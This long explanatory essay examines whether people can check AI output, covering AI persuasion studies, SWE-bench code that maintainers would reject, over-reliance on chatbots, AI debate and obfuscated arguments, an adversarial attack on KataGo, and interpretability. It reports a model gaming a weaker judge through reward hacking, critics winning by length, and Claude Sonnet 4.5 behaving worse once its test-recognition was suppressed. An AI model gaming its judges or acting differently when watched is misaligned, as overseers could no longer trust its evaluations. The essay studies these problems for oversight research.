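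The false claims were probably a side effect of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. An accurate model might therefore be just as persuasive, but people didn't seem to resist the inaccurate ones.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people after each conversation whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (correlation 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

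The same researchers compared AI with leading competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers then limited the AI to human speed and length, which reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Under these limits, it did no better than debaters who had by then practised against it. This is stronger evidence than the earlier correlation because the researchers deliberately changed the amount of text, although shorter replies may also have been weaker in other ways.

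A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, but checking 37 claims at two minutes each would take more than an hour. Someone might reasonably change her mind without checking, since most of what she hears may be true. But she would probably have changed it just as much if more of it had been false.

The accuracy figures from 2025 describe models that companies have since replaced, and some of the models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders. The link between persuasion and the number of claims also held for the newer models and the human persuaders, so it seems to depend more on how people respond to arguments than on any one model. Among the people the researchers could contact again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

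### Work that is cheap to produce and expensive to check

Workplaces have the same problem of volume. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which the cost of doing a task with AI falls quickly, but the cost of checking the result falls much more slowly because checking takes human time and experience. They call the difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check the "measurability gap". In their model, growth eventually depends less on intelligence than on how much work people can check.

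Suppose a programmer takes eight hours to write a software change, a colleague takes one hour to review it, and each costs $100 an hour. The change costs $900, and skipping the review would save 11%. If an AI system writes the change for $1, the total falls to $101, and skipping the review would save 99%. Even if the writing were free, the change would still cost $100 unless the company reviewed it less carefully or not at all.

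The review is still worth doing if it prevents more than $100 of damage on average. But the company may not pay for all the damage, and its competitors may have stopped reviewing. A reviewer can also check only eight changes a day, while the AI system might write hundreds. Reviewers then become scarce, and their time costs more.

*Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article by Murray from the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes the "hollow" economy that the economists fear, in which output grows quickly but much of it is less useful than it appears because nobody has checked it. Companies may use AI to check AI, but two systems with the same assumptions can make the same mistakes. AI may also take over the junior work through which people learn to review. Catalini expects companies that understand these risks and accept liability for them to profit.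 Liability would also give a company more reason to pay for the $100 review.

The model is a theoretical argument and does not measure how much unchecked work exists. It applies least to work that a machine can check against an exact specification, such as a proof written in Lean.

Software companies already rely on automatic tests, which cost almost nothing to run, but code that passes them may not be good enough to use. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives AI agents real problems from open-source projects and tests their code. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked whether the people who maintain such projects would accept the code ("PRs", or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project's code).

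Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. Because reviewers can be inconsistent, METR also had them judge human-written changes and adjusted the results accordingly. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the score from the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, some broke other parts of the software, and some didn't do what they were supposed to.

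The AI agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, could not revise their work after a reviewer's comments. Current agents may do better. The limits of the tests will probably outlast the 24-point figure, since a test of whether one problem is fixed may not show whether the code will be easy to maintain. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests for one particular solution, so the tests may reject a different solution that works.

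### Lack of time, misplaced trust and lack of skill

A person may accept bad work because she has no time to check it, because she trusts the system too much to try, or because she couldn't find the fault if she tried. More time helps only in the first case.

The judges in Wen and colleagues' reading task had only three minutes for passages that averaged perhaps 3,800 words, which takes most people about a quarter of an hour to read. The official answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so the questions were not beyond ordinary readers.

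But people don't always use extra time to check. In their second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. When people answered without the chatbot, the limit reduced correct answers from 47% to 33%. Those who consulted the chatbot, though, followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%).

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether motivation would help. Some participants earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the others. The two groups were otherwise alike, so the difference came from how carefully people checked rather than from their ability.

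Even the motivated group answered only 46% of questions correctly when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64% without it. Many of them were therefore following wrong answers to questions they could have solved themselves.

In each of the first two experiments, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were better at resisting wrong answers in the first experiment but not in the second. About a third of the people in the second experiment used the chatbot once or never, and they did about as well as people do without it. Avoiding AI answers is harder when they appear without anyone asking for them.

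The experiment combined payments with immediate feedback, so it can't show which helped more. The researchers could give that feedback only because they knew the answers. Someone who asks an AI system about a pension reform, or whether a program has security holes, can't find out immediately whether she was right to accept its advice, so she may trust it too much for years without realizing it.

Lack of skill is the hardest cause to study by itself. The students in Wen and colleagues' programming task were short of both time and skill, so the experiment can't separate their effects. METR's maintainers had the skill to see faults the tests had missed. A customer who can't read code would have only the test results, and neither more time nor more suspicion of AI would show her which half of the changes to reject. She would need help from someone who could read the code, or perhaps from a second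 AI system that looked for faults.

She could also refuse any change she didn't understand, but then she would lose the good ones too. The experiments on AI advice mostly measure how often people accept wrong answers, but a lack of skill can also lead people to reject right ones. Manheim imagines an AI system that predicts better than doctors whether a treatment will work, and rightly recommends one they would normally advise against. Doctors who had plenty of time and didn't trust AI too much would probably reject the recommendation, and they might never learn that the patient would have recovered.

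## Can rival experts and other AI systems help people judge?

A customer who gets a programmer or a second AI system to check code still has to decide whom to believe, which seems to require the knowledge she lacks. Socrates raises the same problem in Plato's *Charmides*, from the fourth century BC, when he asks how anyone could tell a real doctor from an impostor. He concludes that only another doctor could judge whether what the man says about illness is true and whether his treatments are right.

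Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, accepts much of this but argues that relying on experts can still be rational. A patient may have no evidence about what is causing her irregular heartbeat, and might not understand the evidence if she saw it. She can still have good reasons to believe that her cardiologist has good reasons for the diagnosis. If she insisted on working everything out for herself, her beliefs would be cruder and less reliable.

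Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig thinks either people can know things without having the evidence, or the group knew something that none of its members did.

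Under Hardwig's conditions, a patient can trust a doctor who trusts a researcher, but the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence. If an AI system reaches an answer by reasoning that nobody can follow, there may be no such person. Hardwig also offers little help when experts disagree. He says that a layperson should then suspend judgement or, if she has to decide, accept that her choice isn't rational.

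### Two experts who disagree

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful. He lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between two experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified people think of them, their interests, and their past records.

Suppose a town council owns an old dam, and none of the councillors is an engineer. One AI system advises that the dam is safe for another ten years, and another advises urgent repairs.

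Goldman thinks people who can't tell whether a claim about water pressure in the soil is true can still learn something from how experts argue about it. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth replies are weaker evidence, because a well-coached witness can give them too. Neither sign is strong evidence with language models, which can produce a fluent answer to any objection within seconds, whether or not the answer is good.

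Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. If one of the council's systems came from a firm that repairs dams, the councillors could allow for that. But the makers of two general-purpose systems have much the same interest in keeping the council as a customer. Both may also have trained their systems on people's approval. A bias that both systems share gives the council no reason to prefer either, and Goldman notes that outsiders find it hard to detect a bias shared by a whole field.

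The council could check a human engineer's degrees, licences and references. The nearest equivalents for AI are benchmark scores and reports by outside evaluators such as METR. These help rule out a poor system, but two leading systems may have almost the same scores, and the scores may not cover old dams. Evaluators also have trouble judging a system that is better than they are.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. An astronomer in 2000 needs special knowledge to predict an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day can see whether it happens. People who watch many such predictions come true can recognise an expert without becoming experts. Track records are in one respect easier to get for AI than for people. The council could give each system the records of 200 old dams and compare its answers with what later happened to them, while few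 engineers would agree to such a test. The test works only if the results were not in the systems' training data and the old dams are similar enough to the council's own.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* objects that methods like Goldman's won't reliably lead laypeople to better-justified judgements. One reason to agree is that using the methods also takes some expertise, such as knowing which benchmark matters, whether an unanswered point was important, and which old dams are a fair comparison. This is a serious difficulty for arguments and appraisals, but less serious for a track record with obvious outcomes, because a councillor can count how many dams failed. Goldman admits that laypeople can only occasionally get such records.

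### When agreement is evidence

The council could also ask more systems and see which side most of them take, but Goldman warns against simply counting opinions. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he says, their agreement is no further evidence that he is right.

He uses probabilities to show why. Suppose the council starts out thinking that the dam is as likely to be safe as unsafe, so the odds are 1 to 1. Two systems then both say that it is safe. The new odds are

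1 × P(first says "safe" if it is safe) / P(first says "safe" if it isn't) × P(second agrees if it is safe) / P(second agrees if it isn't).

If each system is right 90% of the time, the first ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The second ratio is also 9 if the systems make their mistakes independently, but it is only 1 if the second system copies the first.

| Second system | Chance that the dam is safe if both say so | Share of the first system's mistakes on which the second disagrees |
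|---|---|---|
| Makes its mistakes independently | 98.8% | 90% |
| Repeats 60% of the first system's mistakes | 93.5% | 40% |
| Copies the first system | 90% | 0% |

Experts in the same field are rarely independent, because they have had many of the same teachers and read the same work. Language models have even more in common. They learn from much of the same text, and developers sometimes train one model on another's answers. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared several hundred models and found that when two of them got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer much more often than by chance. The more accurate models, which people are most likely to consult, tended to make similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

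Discussion between similar systems can also make their judgments worse. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) set up panels of seven AI judges and instructed some to start from a true belief about a topic and the others from a false one. When all seven were copies of one model, discussion didn't improve their accuracy, which was 50.9% before and 48.1% after. Judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority adopted it 8.6% of the time.

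Panels that drew on five different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, and mistaken minorities now changed their answers more often than correct ones did. The judges in those panels also had different invented backgrounds, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from mixing the models. Still, the council would be wise to consult systems from different makers and, more importantly, to add evidence that doesn't come from a language model, such as readings from gauges inside the dam.

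### Why rivalry can reveal the truth

Rival experts can help even someone who can't tell which of them is the better expert, because each has a reason to disclose what the other leaves out. A shrewd listener will believe little of what a single biased adviser says if nobody can check it. In 1986 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed how competition between advisers can help if they can withhold evidence but not fake it.

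Suppose the builder who wants a homeowner to spend more on repairs has a rival, an insurer who wants her to spend less. The builder shows her photographs of every rotten timber, and the insurer shows her photographs of every sound one. If she is about to spend too little, the builder has a photograph that will change her mind, and the insurer has one if she is about to spend too much. She therefore reaches the right figure even if she never wonders what either is hiding. If she saw only the builder's photographs, she would need to be suspicious of what he left out.

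This works only if at least one adviser wants to correct her and has the evidence to do so, whichever wrong decision she is leaning towards. Two builders who wanted more work would both fail to mention the sound timbers. She must also be able to understand the evidence.

AI developers can set AI systems against each other by rewarding one for finding faults in another's answers. Ensuring that the evidence is genuine and easy to understand will be harder, because AI systems can fake photographs and much of what they offer in support of an answer is further argument.

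### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using this kind of rivalry to train AI systems. Debate is one form of scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI on tasks they can't judge unaided. The simplest version has four steps.

1. Two systems, Alice and Bob, receive the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
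3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner earns a reward at the loser's expense, and training strengthens whatever helped it win.

The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

In Irving and colleagues' example, a judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of defending Alaska, she would have lost. The judge had to be able to assess the last point, but didn't have to think of the passport problem or know everything about either place.

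A second example shows how little the judge may need to check. Suppose Alice claims there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob chooses which half to challenge.

| Range | Alice's total | True total | How Alice splits her total | Bob's challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
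| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 9 is prime, 10 isn't | 9 |

The judge only has to confirm that Alice's figures add up and that 9 isn't prime. If a total is wrong, the count for at least one of its halves must be wrong too, so Bob can always find something to challenge. For a count of the primes up to a million, 20 challenges would be enough, and the judge would still have to test only one number.

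Irving and colleagues show that a judge who can make only quick checks can get the right answer to any question in the class PSPACE if two rivals debate it and both argue perfectly. Interactive proofs reach the same class, using random questions instead of an opponent. If one system answers without a rival and the judge checks its answer, the class is NP.

Irving and colleagues call this result only an analogy, because real systems don't argue perfectly. The result also assumed that an honest debater could carry out an impossibly large number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) addresses this with debates that an honest side can win using a practical amount of computing, even against an opponent with far more.

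In the first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters took turns choosing them, one trying to help it and the other trying to fool it. OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), warned that people might do worse, because they may be too biased to judge even a simple point fairly.

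### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Bob could win the debate about primes because he knew which of Alice's numbers were false. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in all the roles and found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments and had no solution.

Barnes's example was also about primes. Suppose a 2,000-digit number is the product of two 1,000-digit primes, but Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides its possible factors, up to its square root, into a thousand ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of these thousand claims is false. Bob can know that Alice is wrong, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But he can't find the factors in any practical amount of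 time, so he can only guess which claim to challenge, with a one in a thousand chance of being right.

In this case Bob could win by explaining the quick test, but on many questions he won't have an alternative like that. The judge can't just take his word that Alice's argument has a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. The case for a dam's safety might rest on thousands of estimates, and perhaps neither system could identify which of them was wrong.

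*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has Bob estimate how likely each claim is to be true, instead of choosing the false one. He could give each of Alice's thousand claims a 99.9% chance, so he expects one to be false. Alice then has to challenge one of his estimates. If she doesn't know where the flaw is either, she can't identify the badly wrong estimate, so hiding the flaw no longer helps her.

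This result is theoretical, and it guarantees that an honest Alice wins only if her conclusion would survive small errors in Bob's estimates. Some sound arguments fail that condition because they have so many steps that small errors add up.

### What experiments have found

Researchers have mostly tested debate on questions with known answers. In some of the best-known experiments, including those of Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. Debate helped both human and AI judges. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the benefit shrank when judges could read the story too. Some of the benefit must therefore have come from debaters finding useful passages, which helps judges who lack facts more than judges who cannot understand the material.

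In a critique, which is simpler than a debate, one AI system lists possible faults in an answer and a person checks them. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which people found modestly more flaws in summaries when they had AI-written critiques. It also proposes a test that works even if nobody knows the perfect answer. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in an answer, show people either the original or the flawed version, and measure whether AI help makes them more likely to find the flaw. Elasky and colleagues point out that AI critics sometimes invent problems. They also cite earlier work in which larger models were better critics but also gave answers that were harder to criticise.

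Two more recent experiments tested debate on people who already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after a conversation with a single AI adviser.

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people and chose scientific and technical topics that few of them would know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false general belief about their topic. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who talked to a single adviser.

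The result is less impressive than it looks because the debate group had only about 90 people and began below the 50% expected from guessing. If everyone had guessed after the debate, the group would still have scored 57.6% or higher about 9% of the time. The difference between the two groups' final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, could also be due to chance.

The single adviser was at a disadvantage too, because the researchers made it argue for the wrong answer half the time. If it had persuaded everyone, half of them would have been right. Real AI advisers are usually right much more often, but this creates a different difficulty. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that it is hard to help people who have already seen an answer from a system that is right most of the time but not always. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a more general reason to want an opponent, which is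 that many of the judges' mistakes in earlier experiments with human advisers happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

People's confidence after a debate was some guide to whether they were right. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the judges. Combining separate votes also helped. Groups that voted after a debate were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before it. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

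AI judges could save people time, but their results are mixed. With the same debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues suggest a reason for such differences. They paired five stronger models with weaker AI judges on programming and logic problems. In three pairs, adding a critic made the judge clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because it accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong ones. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting mistakes, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting mistakes, the judge checked less once it had a critic, and debate made no difference. Further rounds of argument after the first critique did not help in any pair.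 Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but it would be easy to test a critic and a judge this way before relying on them.

### As the gap grows

A method that works for today's systems may fail for more capable ones. Elasky and colleagues summarise a 2025 study in which Joshua Engels and colleagues tested this in four games, including debate. Engels and colleagues measured the gap between the overseer and the system it oversaw in Elo points, the scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. For a given gap, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games it succeeded less often as the other system became stronger.

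Very weak judges may do better when AI advisers cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their differences step by step instead of competing. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The weak judges no longer had to choose between two sophisticated arguments. But if both advisers make the same mistake, they won't disagree about it, and the judge won't learn of it.

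A system trained on a judge's rewards may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge gave higher and higher rewards while fewer answers were right. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak for much longer. A model trained with the answer key reached 77.3%.

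The critic helped only because Kenton and colleagues limited its critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. People may have a similar weakness, since AI persuaders lost their advantage over human debaters when researchers limited how much they could write. But a short limit can stop an honest critic from explaining a complicated fault.

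### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

Irving and colleagues compared debate to the board game Go. A beginner can't tell whether a top program's move is good, but she can watch two copies of the program play on from that move and see which side wins.

In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues discovered a weakness in that comparison. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. It learned to let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then surround the ring, a danger that KataGo did not detect until too late. The attacking program was otherwise so poor at Go that amateurs could easily beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied its games and learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help.

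A checker therefore doesn't have to be better than a system to find a serious fault in it, and people may understand the fault once they see it. But two copies of KataGo playing each other would probably not reveal this fault, because neither would notice the danger to the ring. A beginner who judged by their games could easily reach the wrong conclusion. The same could happen in a debate between two copies of a language model.

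Wang, Gleave and colleagues also had advantages that people checking advice often lack. Their program could play a huge number of games against a copy of KataGo that didn't change, and the rules of Go settled who had won each time. A council can't find the errors in an AI system's advice by letting thousands of dams fail. It could test the system on simulated dams, but only for the kinds of failure that somebody had thought to simulate. Even in Go, after KataGo's developers trained it on positions of this kind, researchers found new versions of the attack that still worked.

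## Can people keep up by learning from the systems?

Kellin Pelrine learned to beat KataGo by studying another program's games. If people could usually learn from AI systems this way, a comprehension gap would be temporary, and nobody would have to rely for long on track records or rival advisers. But some reasoning might be beyond any person, and systems may produce even the reasoning people could follow faster than people can learn it.

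### Is anything beyond human understanding?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that has an explanation. He starts from a basic result in computer science that even a simple computer can run any program a more powerful one can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks the human brain is general-purpose in the same sense. If so, a cleverer being could think faster and remember more, but it couldn't understand anything that people could never understand. People can also extend their own speed and memory with paper and machines.

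The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that theory. A monkey, for example, will never understand electrons. Human brains evolved too, so McGinn expects them to have limits as well. His main example is how the brain produces consciousness. People know their experiences through introspection and their brains through observation, and he argues that neither method can give them the concept that links the two.

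Deutsch's argument assumes too quickly that people can understand whatever they can compute. A clerk with endless paper could work through a chess program's whole calculation and learn which move it chose without knowing why the move was good. McGinn's comparison with monkeys also has a weakness, because people can state the questions they can't answer, while a monkey can't even ask what an electron is. People have also used mathematics to reason about things nobody can picture, such as curved four-dimensional spacetime. It is hard to see what evidence could settle the dispute, because people can't tell a theory they will never understand from one they haven't understood yet.

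Practical limits may matter sooner. Psychologists estimate that people can keep only about four unfamiliar items in mind at once. Reading the unpublished prose version of the Riemann proof at a page an hour would take one person about 125 working years. A team of 125 could split it up and finish in a year, but each member would have read less than 1% of it.

Experts get around limited memory by learning concepts. A grandmaster sees a castled king behind its pawns as one familiar pattern, where a beginner sees five separate pieces. A new concept can shorten a long argument in the same way, but a suitable one may not exist. Mathematicians proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 by having a computer check well over a thousand cases, and a simpler proof from 1997 still needed 633. So even if Deutsch is right, people might understand an AI system's reasoning only decades after they had to act on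 it.

### Learning new ideas from AlphaZero

The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) nonetheless showed that researchers could find many human chess concepts in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

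They first checked whether AlphaZero's play was likely to contain concepts missing from grandmasters' play. They ran positions from both sets of games through the network and counted how many independent patterns of activity each set produced. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 and the grandmasters' games 7,857. The count is only a rough stand-in for the number of concepts, but the difference suggested that AlphaZero's play contained something extra.

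A neural network represents each position as long lists of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a set of weights, one for each number in such a list, which together give every position a score. To find the weights, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They required that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every move t.

Here v is the set of weights, z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after move t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the list for a rejected line. The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching activation and adding the results. Among the sets of weights that met this condition, the researchers chose the one with the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero.

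Suppose a network had only three activations, with values of 5, 2 and 7 on the chosen line and 3, 2 and 9 on the rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give the chosen line a score of 5 and the rejected line a score of 3, so whatever the first activation represents might be a reason for the choice. The weights (0, 0, 1) give scores of 7 and 9, so they fail because the chosen line scores lower. AlphaZero might also have chosen a line to avoid something, and for those cases the researchers reversed the inequality.

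This method produces many candidates, including familiar ideas and patterns that apply to only one position. To filter them, Schut and colleagues tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't seem to know it. They chose a version that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

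The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved puzzles based on those concepts, usually four per concept. Then they saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named the concepts or described them in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
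|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then moved the bishop to the same square. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which are normally worth much less. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but a grandmaster called this kind of idea "not natural".

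The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But with results this mixed, the standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.3. The gain may well be real, but it is much less certain than reported.

The experiment also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in randomly chosen positions, although the researchers had made that comparison with the AI student. Without such a group, the experiment can't rule out that the players simply learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it is less likely for players who search for unusual ideas all the time. They call the study a proof of concept.

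Even if the gains are real, they show only that the players could apply an idea to new positions. Understanding an idea also includes being able to explain it and say when it would fail, which the players didn't have to do. Even the researchers could describe the concepts only tentatively.

Chess is also an unusually easy subject for this kind of teaching. A program can supply a reliable answer to each puzzle, and the students were among the best players alive. Some of what a network has learned may be harder to extract. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers may rely less on human concepts or store them in a form the researchers'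 method doesn't detect.

In *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer point out that chess programs have become coaches and that more people play chess than ever. This is good evidence that people can go on learning after machines overtake them. But the best players still can't beat the best programs, so people can learn from a system without catching up with it.

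### Interpretation as a scientific job

Ted Chiang's very short story *Catching crumbs from the table*, published in *Nature* in 2000, takes the form of an editorial. In it, people with enhanced minds, or metahumans, do all the original research and share it through direct links between brains. Ordinary scientists have turned to "hermeneutics", the interpretation of difficult texts such as scripture. Some decipher translations of metahuman papers, and others take metahuman devices apart to learn the physics behind them.

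In Chiang's fictional editorial, some people object that interpreting metahuman science is a waste of time, like Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could already get European steel. The editorial answers that interpreters may notice uses that metahumans would overlook, such as a treatment that gradually raises ordinary minds to the metahuman level. The same reasoning applies to real AI systems, because people who study a system's discovery may want to solve problems other than the one the system was working on.

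In a short story in *Import AI 482* (2026), an issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark imagines a treaty that requires people to explain every machine discovery before machines may use it. He calls the field of interpreting these discoveries "machine hermeneutics". The Chinese news article *Anthropic预言机器诠释学将诞生 人机理解新挑战* (2026) reports that he has also predicted on X that the widening gap will create such a discipline. In another of his stories, in *Import AI 473*, interpreters hold seminars with the last human experts to look for links between the experts' work and the machines' discoveries.

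The treaty in Clark's story works at first. Then machines use their discoveries to design new equipment, and use that equipment to make further discoveries, so people have to understand every step. If each discovery took a team a year to understand, ten teams could understand ten unconnected discoveries in a year. But if each discovery made sense only to someone who understood the one before, it would take ten years to understand the tenth, however many people joined in. Clark says people may spend tens or hundreds of times longer understanding machine-written mathematics than the machines spent producing it.

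Mathematicians already explain some AI results to their colleagues. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes how nine mathematicians checked the argument, simplified it and rewrote it for their colleagues. They published their paper on the day OpenAI announced the result. An explanation can come quickly when the argument is of manageable length and uses mathematics that experts already know, as this one did.

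People also need a way to tell whether an explanation is any good. If developers rewarded an AI system whenever readers said they understood, it might learn to make readers feel they understood, whether or not they did, much as training on people's approval can make wrong answers more convincing. The chess experiment suggests that a better test is to see whether readers can solve new problems, though this works only where somebody can recognise a correct solution.

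Clark's interpreters learn by walking through huge buildings that represent the machines' ideas, and they come to suspect that the buildings are also training them to think like the machines. A less dramatic worry is that a system that teaches people its reasoning also chooses which parts to teach. Those people would be like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal, who knows only about the projects her agent mentions.

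### Looking inside the systems

Learning what a system has discovered is different from learning how the system works. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to learn how systems work by working out what a network's internal activity means. In late 2025, the introduction to the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes research, described the team's aim as understanding how large language models work internally.

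On 3 December 2026 the team's Jack Lindsey announced a narrower goal in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, so the team would concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. It had made better progress at translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence, and a translation, like a model's written reasoning, could be fluent but wrong.

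Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had described a similar change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that recognition, the model behaved somewhat worse. The researchers had learned something useful about its good test results without fully understanding how it worked.

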